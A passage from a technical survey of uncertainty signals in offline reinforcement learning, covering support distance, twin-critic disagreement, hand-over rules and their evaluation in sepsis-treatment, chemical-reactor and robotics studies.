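Restoring all the candidates switches the filter off in the states where every option is doubtful, which is where a hand-over to a person would be most useful. Pei and colleagues intend a clinician to review each recommendation, but the algorithm returns only the action and a written rationale that contains no critic values, so the clinician would not learn that every option had failed the test.

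The system was tested on records from 500 MIMIC-III patients. Survival counts as +1 and death as −1, with discounting, so no policy can be worth more than 1. Because the system treated no patients, its value was estimated from the records using two methods. Fitted Q evaluation (FQE) trains a new critic on the records to predict the policy's return. The doubly robust estimate corrects that prediction with recorded outcomes, giving more weight to patients whose treatment resembled the policy's choices. The clinicians' policy scored 0.567 by FQE and 0.667 by the doubly robust estimate.

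| Imitation model | Filter | FQE | Doubly robust (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model, 4 billion parameters | yes | 0.685 | 0.881 (0.762 to 0.968) |
| Language model, 4 billion parameters | no | 0.678 | 1.022 (0.821 to 1.195) |
| Language model, 14 billion parameters | yes | 0.722 | 0.892 (0.760 to 0.985) |
| Language model, 14 billion parameters | no | 0.699 | 0.857 (0.099 to 1.081) |
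| Small numerical network | yes | 0.711 | 0.880 (0.788 to 0.999) |
| Small numerical network | no | 0.769 | 0.887 (0.760 to 1.002) |

Choosing by value accounts for most of the improvement over the clinicians. The filter narrowed the intervals, but it hardly changed FQE for the language models and lowered it for the numerical network.

The narrower intervals are weak evidence because they come from very few patients. A patient's weight is a product of ratios, one for each decision. If each of ten recorded treatments is twice as likely under the new policy as under the clinicians', the weight is 1,024. With the smaller language model and the filter, the 500 patients were equivalent to about 1.9 equally weighted ones, and a single patient accounted for two-thirds of the total weight. FQE avoids these weights but depends on another critic that extrapolates from the same kind of records. Pei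 and colleagues therefore describe the gap as a ranking signal rather than calibrated uncertainty. At a second hospital, where they refitted the critics, the system's estimated advantage over clinicians was 0.058, with an interval from −0.043 to 0.172.

### A support term for a chemical reactor

In *Uncertainty-Aware Hybrid Offline Reinforcement Learning with Online Action Selection*, Chan, Evripidou and colleagues (2026) control the start-up of a simulated polymer reactor using a log of 100 start-ups run by conventional controllers. Every 30 minutes, their controller sets the coolant temperature and the feed of the chemical that starts the reaction.

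The critic is a Gaussian process, which gives an expected return μ and a standard deviation σ for each action. It predicts the return if the old controllers take over after this one action, so its training needs no bootstrapping. The controller then searches for the action with the highest value of

μ − κσ

minus a small penalty for changing the settings. Far from the data, σ rises to a fixed ceiling and μ returns to the average logged return. With κ = 0, an action that nobody has tried can therefore look better than a familiar one with a below-average prediction.

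The kernel of a Gaussian process determines how quickly a record's influence fades with distance. Chan and colleagues tried a Matérn-5/2 kernel and a squared-exponential one, which assumes a smoother function and fades faster at long range. They also tested the controller's predecessor, which had a critic made of decision trees and penalized actions that an autoencoder reproduced badly. The last column of the table gives the median share of steps in the first 20 hours that were unusually far from the log.

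| Critic | Penalty | Failed runs | Median return | Far from log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matérn | none (κ = 0) | 13 of 15 | −261,594 | 80% |
| Matérn | κ = 3 | 0 of 15 | 13,464 | 7.5% |
| Squared-exponential | none (κ = 0) | 15 of 15 | 4,267 | 80% |
| Squared-exponential | κ = 3 | 0 of 15 | 13,378 | 48% |
| Decision trees | none | 4 of 15 | 13,020 | 45% |
| Decision trees | autoencoder | 0 of 15 | 13,393 | 35% |

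Without an uncertainty penalty, the controller failed differently with each kernel. In the failed Matérn runs, it raised the coolant temperature to the maximum of 400 K, although the highest value in the log was 344.4 K, and the reactor overheated to more than 550 K. With the squared-exponential kernel, the predictions became flat, so the small penalty on changes made the controller keep its previous settings, and the polymer concentration stuck near 84 kg/m³ instead of reaching 100.

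The kernels also needed different weights. The Matérn version had no failures in 60 runs with κ between 0.5 and 3. The squared-exponential version still failed in 12 of 15 runs at κ = 0.25, and it mostly operated outside the range of the log until κ reached 3. At the states it visited with κ = 0.5, the most attractive unfamiliar action had a predicted return 200 to 400 higher than the logged actions. Its σ was about 200 and theirs was below 30, so its penalty was at most 100 larger, too little to offset its higher predicted return.

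Tests on held-out logged runs did not reveal this. Both versions explained about 98% of the variance in returns, and their 95% intervals contained 94% of the outcomes. Chan and colleagues caution that the kernel may not be the only cause of the difference, since the two versions also differed in how they summarized the log and how long they trained. The team also chose κ = 3 on the same noise sequences that it used for the final results, and tested only one simulator with one starting state.

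The autoencoder results show how much a penalty's effect depends on the critic. At one logged state, the penalty varied by only 0.024 units of return across all possible actions, while the tree critic's values varied by 247. Yet removing the penalty led to four failures. A tree critic gives many neighbouring actions the same value, and the small penalty broke ties in favour of familiar ones. With the squared-exponential critic at κ = 0, the same penalty made the results worse, and all 15 runs overheated.

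### A simple rule with two signals

A monitor that uses both support distance and twin-critic disagreement could work as follows.

```
SETTING THE CUTOFFS
hold out whole episodes from the log before training
for each held-out pair (s, a):
    d(s, a) = mean distance to the k nearest training pairs
    u(s, a) = |Q1(s, a) - Q2(s, a)|
d_max = 97.5th percentile of the held-out distances
u_max = 97.5th percentile of the held-out gaps

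doubtful(s, a):
    d(s, a) > d_max  or  u(s, a) > u_max

AT EACH DECISION
a = action from the learned policy
if a is not doubtful:
    carry out a
else:
    b = action from the fallback policy
    if b is not doubtful:
        carry out b
    else:
        send the state, both actions and the reasons
        for the flags to a person
```

Each signal flags 2.5% of the held-out pairs, so together they flag between 2.5% and 5%. Holding out whole episodes keeps near-copies of training pairs out of the held-out set, where they would make both cutoffs too low.

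With the cutoffs used earlier for the four candidates (0.1 for distance and 1 for the gap), the rule passes only A. If it used "and" instead of "or", it would flag only C, which would reduce false alarms but also pass B.

The rule also checks the fallback action, so it does not accept a doubtful action just because every alternative is doubtful too. It works only if a person can respond in time. A robot that must act within milliseconds would need a safe default instead, such as slowing to a stop.

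### Why a 5% cutoff may not flag 5% of a policy's actions

A percentile cutoff fixes the share of logged state-action pairs that a signal flags. The policy chooses different actions, which lead to different states, so the share of its decisions that are flagged can be higher or lower. Suppose physicians gave a standard dose in 95% of cases and a high dose in 5%, and the cutoff flags only the high dose. The monitor would then flag every decision if the policy always gives the high dose, and none if it always gives the standard dose.

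In the reactor experiments, Chan and colleagues counted a step as far from the log if its mean distance to the ten nearest records exceeded the 99th percentile for held-out logged runs. The cutoff therefore flags about 1% of held-out logged steps, but for the controllers in the table it flagged a median of 7.5% to 80% of start-up steps. Because the share depends on the controller, no single correction would fix the cutoff.

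Choosing the best of several candidates can move a policy's actions far from the imitation model's usual choices, even when that model proposes every candidate. In the sepsis system, if the language model proposes the highest-ranked treatment 10% of the time, that treatment appears at least once in eight draws, and so is recommended, 57% of the time.

The share of flagged actions also depends on how the policy uses its critics. A policy that maximizes critic 1 alone tends to choose actions that critic 1 overrates. The gap between the critics is often large for these actions, so the monitor flags more of them. A policy that maximizes the lower of the two critics' values gets fewer flags, even if the errors that both critics share are just as large. A small gap is therefore weaker evidence of accuracy if training has pushed the policy towards small gaps.

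Maximization also makes confidence bounds less reliable. If the Gaussian process is well calibrated, the true expected return of one fixed action exceeds μ − 3σ with a probability of 99.87%. But the reactor controller compares several hundred actions and picks the one with the highest bound. If 300 actions were equally good and their errors independent, there would be about a 33% chance that at least one bound was too high, and the controller would then always pick an action with such a bound. Errors at neighbouring actions are usually similar, so the real probability should be lower, but it can still be well above the 0.13% for a single fixed action. Chan and colleagues likewise note that the 99.87% applies neither to all candidates at once nor to a whole run.

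### What conformal guarantees require

Conformal prediction sets a cutoff from n held-out scores and an allowed error rate δ. It sorts the scores in ascending order and takes the one at position (1 − δ)(n + 1), rounded up. With 99 scores and δ = 0.05, the cutoff is the 95th smallest score. A new score then exceeds the cutoff at most 5% of the time, whatever the distribution of the scores.

The guarantee requires the new score to be exchangeable with the held-out ones, meaning every ordering of the 100 scores is equally likely. A new pair from the behaviour policy may meet this condition if the held-out pairs come from separate episodes. A pair from the learned policy generally does not, for the reasons just given.

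Even when the condition holds, the guarantee applies only on average. An overall rate of 5% is compatible with a rate of 100% in a group that makes up 5% of patients. The guarantee also applies to the score rather than to harm, so a cutoff on twin-critic disagreement can limit how often the critics disagree widely, but not how often a value is wrong when they nearly agree.

*Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) corrects for the change of policy by reweighting outcomes recorded under a policy already known to be safe. If the safe policy gives a high dose with probability 0.05 and the new one with probability 0.90, the outcome of each recorded high dose gets a weight of 0.90/0.05 = 18. The method has no outcomes to reweight for a dose the safe policy never gave.

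Prinster and colleagues point out that estimating the risk of many policies in this way, then deploying the boldest one that looks safe, favours policies whose risk the data happen to understate. Maximizing a critic favours overestimates in much the same way. Choosing the policy with the calibration data also breaks the ordinary conformal guarantee. Their method limits the ratio of the new policy's action probabilities to the safe policy's, starting with a limit so low that the two policies are nearly the same. It then raises the limit only while a cautious risk estimate stays within the user's tolerance.

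This requires a safe policy to start from, known action probabilities for both policies, a record of every violation, a bounded measure of harm and an environment that doesn't change. Hospital logs rarely include the action probabilities, so analysts have to estimate them. Long courses of treatment also cause the problem seen in the sepsis evaluation, where multiplying the ratios over many decisions left almost all the weight on a few patients.

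### False alarms and poor fallbacks

At κ = 0.5, the Matérn reactor controller never failed, yet a median of 42% of its 40 start-up steps were far from the logged data. A monitor that called an operator at each of these steps would have done so about 17 times per run without preventing a failure. At κ = 3, it would have called about three times per run.

False alarms usually outnumber real ones when failures are rare. In an invented example, 1% of 10,000 decisions would cause harm, and a flag catches 80% of those but also 10% of the harmless ones. The flag raises 80 real alarms and 990 false ones. If each harm costs 100 and each review costs 2, the reviews cost 2,140 and can save up to 8,000, so the flag is worthwhile even though 93% of its alarms are false. But if reviewers become so used to false alarms that they correct only one in five of the flagged harmful decisions, the saving falls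 to 1,600 and the flag costs more than it saves.

The benefit also depends on what happens after an episode is flagged. On the Hopper training-history log, TD3-N scored 99.3 and imitation 26.6, so handing a random fifth of the episodes to the imitation policy would lower the score by about 15 points. On the expert log, imitation was so much better that handing over every episode would have beaten the switching rule by more than 70 points. A single cutoff would be too strict for one log or too lenient for the other.

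The fallback's average score can still be misleading, because the fallback has to work in the states where the monitor raises a flag. By the time it does, the learned policy may have reached a state where the fallback is extrapolating too. None of the 100 logged start-ups took the reactor much above 360 K, so a policy that imitates them has no example of how to cool a reactor at 500 K.

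## How well the signals track value errors and failures

A hand-over rule justifies its false alarms only if the decisions it flags go wrong more often than the rest. Published tests have found anything from near-perfect correlation to none, partly because researchers counted different things as going wrong. Nearly all of these tests measured disagreement between networks. The closest evidence for support distance on state-action pairs is still Qiao and colleagues' correlation of 0.63 with errors in a predicted next state.

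### Three prediction targets

Researchers can compare a signal with the critic's error on an action, whether that action is out of distribution, or whether the episode fails. The critic's error is the difference between its estimate and the action's true expected return. An action is out of distribution if the behaviour policy would not produce it in that state, but in practice researchers usually apply the label to whatever they altered or removed. Failure is an event such as a robot's fall or a patient's death.

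In the four-action example, suppose actions with a true value below 2.5 lead to failure, so only C fails. B and C are out of distribution under the two-part behaviour policy described earlier. The table compares each signal with all three targets, where value error is the error of the two critics' mean.

| Target | Measure | Support distance (k = 1) | Twin-critic disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the critics' error | Spearman | 0.8 | 0.4 |
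| Out of distribution (B and C) | AUROC | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Failure (C) | AUROC | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Four invented actions can't show which signal is better, but the same four gaps score anywhere from chance to perfect depending on the target.

Value errors and failures can also occur separately in real systems. If a robot is certain to fall, a critic may correctly predict a low return, so there is a failure but no value error. A critic can also be wrong without doing much harm, because an error changes the policy's choice only if it changes which action looks best. *Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL* (2025) describes offline agents with persistently large value errors, but overestimation seemed to affect the agent less on one task, in which a four-legged robot runs using camera input.

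### Measuring a critic's error with rollouts

In a simulator, researchers can measure the true value of any action:

1. Restore the simulator to the state s.
2. Force the action a, whatever the policy would have chosen.
3. Let the policy choose all later actions, and record the discounted return.
4. Repeat with fresh random numbers, and average the returns.

The difference between this average and Q(s, a) is the critic's error. From step 3 onwards, the rollouts have to follow the policy whose value the critic estimates. Otherwise, the measured error includes the difference in value between the two policies.

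How well a signal appears to track value error depends heavily on the number of rollouts per action. If an action's returns have a standard deviation of 10, a perfect critic would appear to be wrong by about 8 on average with one rollout, by 1 with 64 and by 0.18 with 2,000. Suppose a critic is exactly right about half the actions and 5 too high on the others, and a signal separates the two groups perfectly. If we pick one action from each group, the overestimated action has the larger measured error only 54% of the time with one rollout per action, but more than 99% of the time with 64.

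Noise can also make a signal look better than it is, because actions with more random outcomes have larger measured errors. A signal that responds to randomness will therefore seem to track the critic's mistakes. *Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL* used a single rollout for its true values. It also cautions that critics trained by bootstrapping are unlikely to match rollout returns exactly.

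*When Can Learned Uncertainty Be Trusted?* (Prasad, 2026) describes two mistakes that each produced a convincing but wrong result. The first attempt copied the simulator together with its random-number generator, so every rollout from a state replayed the same future. Prasad noticed only because a game with random events had become deterministic. The second attempt compared samples of 200 returns and counted any difference above a fixed threshold as real. Two samples from the same distribution always differ somewhat, and this test wrongly confirmed two-thirds of the model's claims on the basis of noise. The final version used 2,000 rollouts per action and compared each difference with the difference between two halves of one action's rollouts.

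### Why hospital logs cannot supply true values

A hospital can't return a patient to the same condition 64 times and force a different treatment. Its records hold one outcome for the treatment the patient received, and that outcome also depends on the clinicians' later decisions rather than the learned policy's. The records hold no outcome for a treatment nobody gave, which is where a warning matters most. Estimating missing outcomes from similar patients assumes that nearby cases have similar values, which is one of the assumptions under test. A simulator fitted to the records also has to extrapolate for unfamiliar treatments.

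*Towards an Adaptive Social Game-Playing Robot* (2025) faced the same problem with logs of a robot that plays games with people. It compared the critic's average value at the start of an episode with the average logged return, −1.36, and evaluated each training run at the step where the two were closest. This check can reveal exploding values. But the logged return reflects the policy that produced the logs, so a critic that correctly predicts an improvement over that policy appears to overestimate. Comparing averages also doesn't show which individual estimates are wrong, and a monitor has to detect those.

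### A correlation of 0.943 from six averages

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Posterior-Averaged Bellman Flow Matching for Distributional Critics*, report a Spearman correlation of 0.943 between twin-critic disagreement and prediction error. Their critics are distributional, which means they predict the whole distribution of returns from an action as well as its average. Each critic turns random numbers into sample returns. To measure disagreement, Li and colleagues give both critics the same 64 random numbers and compare the resulting returns Z₁ₘ and Z₂ₘ:

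u_Z(s, a) = √( (1/64) Σₘ (Z₁ₘ − Z₂ₘ)² )

u_Z differs from the gap |Q₁ − Q₂|. Suppose both critics predict normally distributed returns with a mean of 5, but one predicts a standard deviation of 1 and the other 3. The gap between their means is zero, while u_Z is about 2. Ordinary twin critics each output a single number, so they can't disagree in this way.

Li and colleagues also tested "unsupported mass", the predicted probability that the return exceeds the 95th percentile of returns in the log. Its correlation with the error was 0.886. Despite its name, it is not a form of support distance, because it depends on how high the predicted return is, not how unusual the action is. So a familiar action can have a lot of unsupported mass if it is correctly predicted to have an excellent return, and a remote action has almost none if its predicted return is mediocre.

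The test used one simulated puzzle task, critics from eight training runs with different random seeds, and 128 held-out state-action pairs. Li and colleagues moved each logged action towards a random one in six steps:

a_δ = (1 − δ)a_log + δa_rand, with δ = 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 or 1

They forced each resulting action and averaged 64 rollouts to get its true value. This gave 128 × 6 × 8 = 6,144 comparisons between a prediction and a measured return, but they averaged the results over pairs and training runs before calculating the correlations. Each correlation therefore uses six points, one for each value of δ.

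For six points, the Spearman correlation is 1 − Σd²/35, where d is the difference between a point's two ranks. Swapping two neighbouring ranks gives Σd² = 2 and a correlation of 0.943, the highest possible value below 1. Two separate swaps give 0.886. The apparent advantage of disagreement over unsupported mass is therefore equivalent to one swap of neighbouring ranks.

Only 6 of the 720 possible orders give a rank correlation of 0.943 or more, so the match is probably not due to chance. But almost any quantity that rises steadily with δ would have about as high a rank correlation with error, whether or not it carries information about individual actions. For example, suppose average disagreement and average error both rise by 1 between δ = 0 and δ = 1, and the values for individual actions scatter independently around these averages with a standard deviation of 1. The correlation between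 disagreement and error would then be only about 0.10 across single actions, but about 0.99 across six averages of 1,024 actions each.

Li and colleagues also used disagreement during training to decide how much to reduce the weight of high returns in the critics' targets. Average overestimation, as a share of the range of logged returns, fell from 0.380 to 0.165. The success rate rose from 0.490 to 0.515, but its standard deviation across runs was about 0.1, so the increase could be chance. More encouragingly, uniform pessimism, which reduced the weights equally everywhere, had lower success rates. It gave 0.455 success with an overestimation of 0.220 at one strength, and 0.365 success with an overestimation of 0.105 at a higher one. Disagreement may therefore have directed pessimism towards the updates that needed it, though this result also comes from a single task.

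### Single decisions in safe reinforcement learning

*BCPPO* (Hou, Chen and Rui, 2026) tested disagreement on individual decisions. The agents learn online and have to limit a cost that is separate from the reward. Five critics predict future cost. They share the same training targets, but each skips a random fifth of the samples in every update. The signal is the standard deviation of their predictions. This setup is quite different from twin critics trained on a fixed log, but the test measures what a monitor would need to know.

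Hou and colleagues ran 15 trained policies for 20 episodes each, which gave 223,607 steps. They calculated each statistic separately for every policy and then averaged the results across policies.

| Target | Measure | Result (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the prediction error | Spearman | −0.030 (−0.168 to 0.096) |
| Largest 10% of errors | AUROC | 0.520 (0.455 to 0.589) |
| Perturbed actions | AUROC | 0.568 (0.528 to 0.607) |
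| Boundary events | AUROC | 0.868 (0.734 to 0.968) |

The first two results are indistinguishable from chance. Hou and colleagues measured each error against the costs in the rest of a single episode, and the earlier example shows how badly single rollouts can hide a good signal. But noise is probably not the whole explanation, because the policies acted deterministically and simulated robots usually add little randomness once an episode has started. It may also have contributed that the critics learned the costs of a policy that varied its actions at random during training, while the test ran a version without that variation.

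Hou and colleagues made the perturbed actions by adding noise to the policy's choice, with a standard deviation of a quarter of the action range. An AUROC of 0.568 is reliably above chance but too low for an alarm. If the scores were normally distributed with equal spread, a cutoff that flagged 5% of the policy's own actions would flag only 8% of the perturbed ones. Nobody carried out the perturbed actions, so the test doesn't show whether the critics were wrong about them.

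The boundary events are the closest of the four to a failure. They occur when the length of the observation vector exceeds 15, which adds a large cost. But Hou and colleagues compared disagreement with the event at the same step, so the high AUROC does not show that disagreement gives advance warning. Neural networks may also disagree more on any extreme input, and these events consist of extreme inputs. Only seven of the 15 policies had steps both with and without such events. In Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, disagreement had an AUROC of 0.911 for boundary events but a correlation of −0.222 with prediction error. On the same policies, it could thus identify the costly states even though it tended to be slightly lower where errors were larger.

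### Removing a region from the critics' data

Chen and colleagues' removal experiment, described earlier, tested models that predict the next state. Hou and colleagues ran a similar experiment on critics. They kept the 15 policies fixed and trained new sets of five critics on 70% of the episodes, after removing a fifth of the possible range of data. One version removed the transitions with the longest observation vectors, and the other removed those farthest along a random direction in the space of states and actions. They also trained a control set of critics on the same number of transitions, drawn from all the training episodes.

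Hou and colleagues used the remaining 30% of episodes to test whether disagreement could identify the missing region. The AUROC rose from 0.585 in the control to 0.753 for the long observations, and from 0.571 to 0.670 for the random direction. When they added strong noise to the control critics' targets, removing data still gave AUROCs 0.126 and 0.110 higher than the noisy control. Missing data therefore raises disagreement, and by more than noisy targets do.

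Removing the data hardly improved how well disagreement ranked prediction errors. The correlation between the two changed by only 0.003 for the long observations and 0.051 for the random direction. Hou and colleagues then trained the critics directly on the observed costs, without bootstrapping. Removing the data now changed the correlation by 0.128 for the long observations, with an interval from 0.040 to 0.243. The change for the random direction was 0.030, which could be due to chance.

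The improvement for long observations fits Ghasemipour and colleagues' argument against shared targets. *CARE-VI* (2026) also notes that twin-critic disagreement cannot capture fluctuations that both critics share.

### An audit of predicted risk

Prasad tests whether a distributional agent correctly predicts the randomness of outcomes (aleatoric uncertainty), rather than whether its average value is wrong. The study is still relevant because Prasad checks single decisions against 2,000 rollouts per action, and because Li and colleagues' disagreement measure also depends on the shape of the predicted distributions.

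Prasad trained 33 agents online, with three distributional algorithms, on simplified versions of three Atari games. Prasad then audited them for states where an agent's network predicted a risk trade-off between its two highest-valued actions, meaning that neither was better at every quantile. The size of the trade-off is the average absolute difference between matching quantiles, minus the absolute difference between the means. Suppose one action always returns 3 and another returns 2 or 4 with equal probability. The quantiles differ by 1 and the means are equal, so the trade-off is 1. If the second action instead returns 4 or 6, it is better at every quantile and there is no trade-off.

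The rollouts refuted between 40% and 95% of the predictions in the top 2% of states by predicted trade-off, depending on the game and the algorithm. After correction for multiple tests, they confirmed none of the predictions at the 1,617 states audited in these games. For QR-DQN, one of the algorithms, the rollouts refuted 79% of the largest predictions. Shuffling the predictions randomly among the states gave 81%, so the network located risk no better than chance.

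A weak audit would also confirm nothing, so Prasad built a corridor environment in which the agent repeatedly chooses between a fixed reward and a gamble of known size. There the same audit confirmed nearly all the real trade-offs, and the correlation between predicted and actual size was 0.92. The games therefore seem to have contained few trade-offs as large as those the networks predicted.

Averaging five networks reduced the share of large predictions that proved wrong in the rollouts from 95% to 57% in one game, but only from 100% to 98% in another. Prasad did not test disagreement between networks as a warning, though one result suggests it might have worked. When one agent predicted a large trade-off, the other agents for that game reproduced a median of only 3.8% of its size, so comparing agents would have shown that most of these predictions were unstable. However, each agent had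 collected its own data, so they were more independent than twin critics that learn from the same log.

### Unfamiliar states in an earlier study

*How to Enable Uncertainty Estimation in Proximal Policy Optimization* (Bykovets, Metz and colleagues, 2022) tested whether disagreement could detect unfamiliar states. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is a popular online algorithm. One version tested had four policy networks and four value networks, and used the standard deviation of the four value estimates as its signal. Like UNIQ's signal, it depends only on the state.

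Bykovets and colleagues created unfamiliar states for simulated robots by changing gravity, friction or body dimensions. The AUROCs for detecting these states from disagreement between the networks were 0.17, 0.74, 0.93 and 0.97 for four robots. The 0.17, for Ant, means the networks usually disagreed more about familiar states than unfamiliar ones. The 0.97, for Walker2d, came from a policy that had collapsed, so its familiar states barely varied and almost anything else stood out. In four Atari games, the unfamiliar states came from levels the agent had never reached, and the AUROCs were between 0.49 and 0.59.

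The agents with four networks are a poor test of disagreement because they had hardly learned their tasks. On Walker2d they scored 129, compared with 2,959 for plain PPO. Masksembles, a method that divides one network into partly overlapping ones, trained much better and had AUROCs between 0.58 and 0.88. The labels also limit how well any signal can do, because the test counts the first few states of an episode with altered gravity as unfamiliar even though they may look normal. Bykovets and colleagues found that strong noise in the observations produced states that were more obviously unfamiliar than those produced by changes to physics or game levels.

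### What could reconcile the results

Li and colleagues' 0.943 and Hou and colleagues' −0.030 don't necessarily conflict, because the first describes averages over 1,024 cases at each level of shift and the second describes individual steps. Averaging removes the variation that a monitor has to deal with when it evaluates a single decision.

*Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that the gap between twin critics early in training explained 77% of the variation in how much separate training runs later disagreed. The same caution applies to this result. Each data point is a whole task, and the target is variation between runs rather than error. Both quantities are also in units of return, so both may be small on tasks where agents get very low returns. The result may still help someone choose which tasks to run more than once.

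The size of the shift also differs. Li and colleagues tested actions ranging from logged to completely random, and An and colleagues' ten critics also separated random actions from logged ones easily. Hou and colleagues' error test covered only actions the policy chose, which probably varied much less in familiarity. If disagreement mainly reflects familiarity, it could work well as a signal when familiarity varies widely and poorly when it hardly varies. The modest AUROC for perturbed actions, which lie between these extremes, is consistent with this.

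How well a signal performs depends on the target it is tested against, even when everything else stays the same. In the removal experiment, the same critics became clearly better at detecting missing data but hardly any better at ranking their errors. That improvement would have scored well on DARL's tests, which favored signals that rise with distance from the data, but it would be of little help to a clinician who wants to know whether a treatment's estimated value is wrong.

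How the test actions are chosen may matter most for offline learning. Li and colleagues chose their shifted actions at random, but an offline policy's search can lead it to overrated actions on which the critics agree. Disagreement could therefore track errors on random actions but miss the errors that the policy exploits.

Calculating the correlation across the 128 pairs separately at each value of δ, using Li and colleagues' existing measurements, would show whether disagreement ranks errors among equally shifted actions. Repeating the rollouts with the trained policy's own choices as the forced actions would test the cases that a monitor has to assess.

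## Whether the signals add anything to simpler measures

A signal that ranks failures well is of little use if an existing measure already catches the same failures. Its usefulness therefore depends on its incremental predictive value, which is how much it improves error prediction when added to the measures already in use. No published study appears to have tested support distance and twin-critic disagreement together for incremental value. Li and colleagues' correlation of 0.943 and Hou and colleagues' correlation near zero both describe disagreement on its own. The evidence on added value comes from ablations, comparisons between rival scores and a robotics team's attempt to choose critics from recorded episodes.

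### Five cheaper measures

| Measure | What it is | Differs between actions in one state? |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour likelihood | The probability or density that a model of the behaviour policy gives to the action | yes |
| Estimated value | The critic's value for the action | yes |
| State distance | The distance from the current state to the nearest logged states | no |
| Policy entropy | How evenly the policy spreads its probability over the actions | no |
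| Time | The number of steps since the episode began | no |

The last three measures can distinguish hard situations from easy ones but can't show which action to avoid. Entropy, −Σ π(a|s) log π(a|s), is 0.69 for a policy that gives two actions equal probability in state s and 0 for one that always picks the same action there. A deterministic policy, such as TD3's, therefore has no useful entropy to monitor.

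Behaviour likelihood overlaps most with support distance, because both measure how unusual an action is. In the four-action example, both rank B and C as more unusual than A and D.

The estimated value can itself be a warning sign, though it is easy to overlook. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists very high predicted values combined with poor results as a symptom of extrapolation error. In the four-action example, the mean of the two critics' values and the gap between them each have a Spearman correlation of 0.4 with the size of the mean's error. A low value can also be a warning, because it may correctly predict a bad outcome. A baseline model should therefore allow risk to rise at both high and low values.

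The starting state alone can be a strong predictor of failure. *Mulligan* (Ankile, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a study of robots trained on precise tasks such as putting a pen in a holder, describes a policy that succeeded 86% of the time, with 95% of its failures in 25% of the starting states. If all starting states are equally likely, the policy failed about 53% of the time in that quarter and about 1% of the time elsewhere. Flagging every episode that started in that quarter would have caught 95% of the failures before the robot moved. This overstates what a real monitor could do, because the failures themselves defined the region. Still, a new signal would have to improve on a record of which starting states led to past failures, and that record needs no critic.

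### How to test for added value

A sound test in a simulator could proceed as follows.

1. Decide what to predict, such as a failure within the next 20 steps or a critic's error measured by rollouts.
2. Run the trained policy for many episodes, and record the five measures, both signals and the outcome at every decision. Logged episodes would test the signals on the behaviour policy's decisions instead.
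3. Set aside whole episodes for the comparison.
4. On the other episodes, fit four models of the same type: the baseline measures alone, the baseline with distance, the baseline with disagreement, and the baseline with both.
5. Give each model the same number of flags on the episodes set aside, and count the failures it catches.
6. Draw whole episodes at random with replacement, recompute the differences between the models, and repeat this several thousand times to get intervals.

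Resampling single decisions would make the intervals too narrow, because decisions from the same episode are correlated. Suppose 1,000 decisions come from 20 episodes of 50 steps, and outcomes within an episode have a correlation of 0.2. They carry about as much information as 93 independent decisions (1,000/(1 + 49 × 0.2)). *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) resamples whole policies rather than single episodes, because all of a policy's episodes share its behaviour and the detectors fitted to its data. For twin critics, this would mean repeating the test with newly trained pairs, since one pair gives only one sample of the gap.

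The same paper also controls for time by pairing each step after a disturbance begins with the same step of an undisturbed copy of the episode. A score that only rises as the episode goes on therefore has an AUROC of 0.5. Without this control, a signal could score well just by rising with time. In the related case of language-model agents, *Last Step Matters* (2026) found that the confidence an agent stated at its final step had an average AUROC of 0.85 for detecting failure. A warning at that step comes too late for a hand-over, and the paper's full title says that early uncertainty cannot predict failure in long tasks.

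The choice of baseline can also decide the result in advance. If the baseline includes both critics' values, or their mean and minimum, a flexible enough model could already compute the gap between them. A fairer comparison gives the baseline only one value, such as the mean, and tests whether adding the gap helps.

*When Offline Selectors Cannot Beat the Best Single Model* (Crosse, Nadelsticher Ruvalcaba et al., 2026) reports an experiment of this kind on single decisions rather than sequences. For each student in an online course, a learned selector chose which of five models to use to predict whether the student would drop out. Its inputs already included the five predicted probabilities. Adding 13 measures of disagreement between the models, such as the differences between each pair, did not materially improve accuracy on new students. The selector could calculate all 13 from its existing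 inputs, so they could only have made the information easier to use. In the main setting, every learned selector had an accuracy within 0.01 of 0.748, while always using the best single model gave 0.762.

### How a good signal can add only three catches

Suppose a policy makes 1,000 decisions, of which 100 lead to failure, and a reviewer has time to check 100.

| Model used to choose the 100 flags | Failures caught | False alarms |
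|---|---|---|
| None (random flags) | 10 | 90 |
| Baseline measures | 40 | 60 |
| Support distance alone | 42 | 58 |
| Baseline and support distance | 43 | 57 |

Support distance alone catches 42 failures and the baseline catches 40, but combining them catches only 43. This can happen if both catch the same 36 failures. The combined model would then gain the six that only support distance catches, but because the reviewer still has only 100 flags, it would lose three that the baseline caught.

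The gain of three is also uncertain. It is the difference between six failures newly caught and three newly missed, so its standard error is about √9 = 3 even if the failures are independent. A 95% interval runs from about −3 to +9. At the same rates, the gain would reach twice its standard error after about 400 failures, or 4,000 decisions. If failures cluster within episodes, more would be needed.

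For a linear model, the added value depends on three correlations. Let r_b be the baseline's correlation with the error, r_d the signal's correlation with the error, and r the correlation between the baseline and the signal. Adding the signal increases the explained share of the variance by

ΔR² = (r_d − r·r_b)² / (1 − r²)

Suppose a simpler measure has a correlation of r_b = 0.40 with the critic's error, and the signal has a correlation of r_d = 0.42. Adding the signal to a linear regression on the simpler measure raises R² by 0.12 if the correlation between the two predictors is r = 0.2, but by only 0.03 if r = 0.8. Published correlations between a signal and the critic's error give r_d but not r.

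A signal that predicts failure poorly on its own may still add a lot to a simpler measure, such as the time step. Early in an episode, more reward lies ahead, so both the critics' values and the gap between them may be larger. Suppose ten early decisions include one failure with a gap of 6 and nine successes with a gap of 4, while ten late decisions include nine failures with a gap of 3 and one success with a gap of 1. The gap's AUROC over all 20 decisions is 0.19, far worse than chance, because most failures are late, when gaps are smaller. Within each group, however, the gap separates failures from successes perfectly. A model that includes the time step could therefore use the gap well, even though the gap would fail a test on its own.

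### Hard situations and bad actions

Suppose half of all states are hard, with an 80% chance of failure whatever the policy does, and the other half are easy, with a 20% chance. A score that only separates hard states from easy ones has an overall AUROC of 0.80 for predicting failure, but it is no better than chance at ranking the actions available in any one state.

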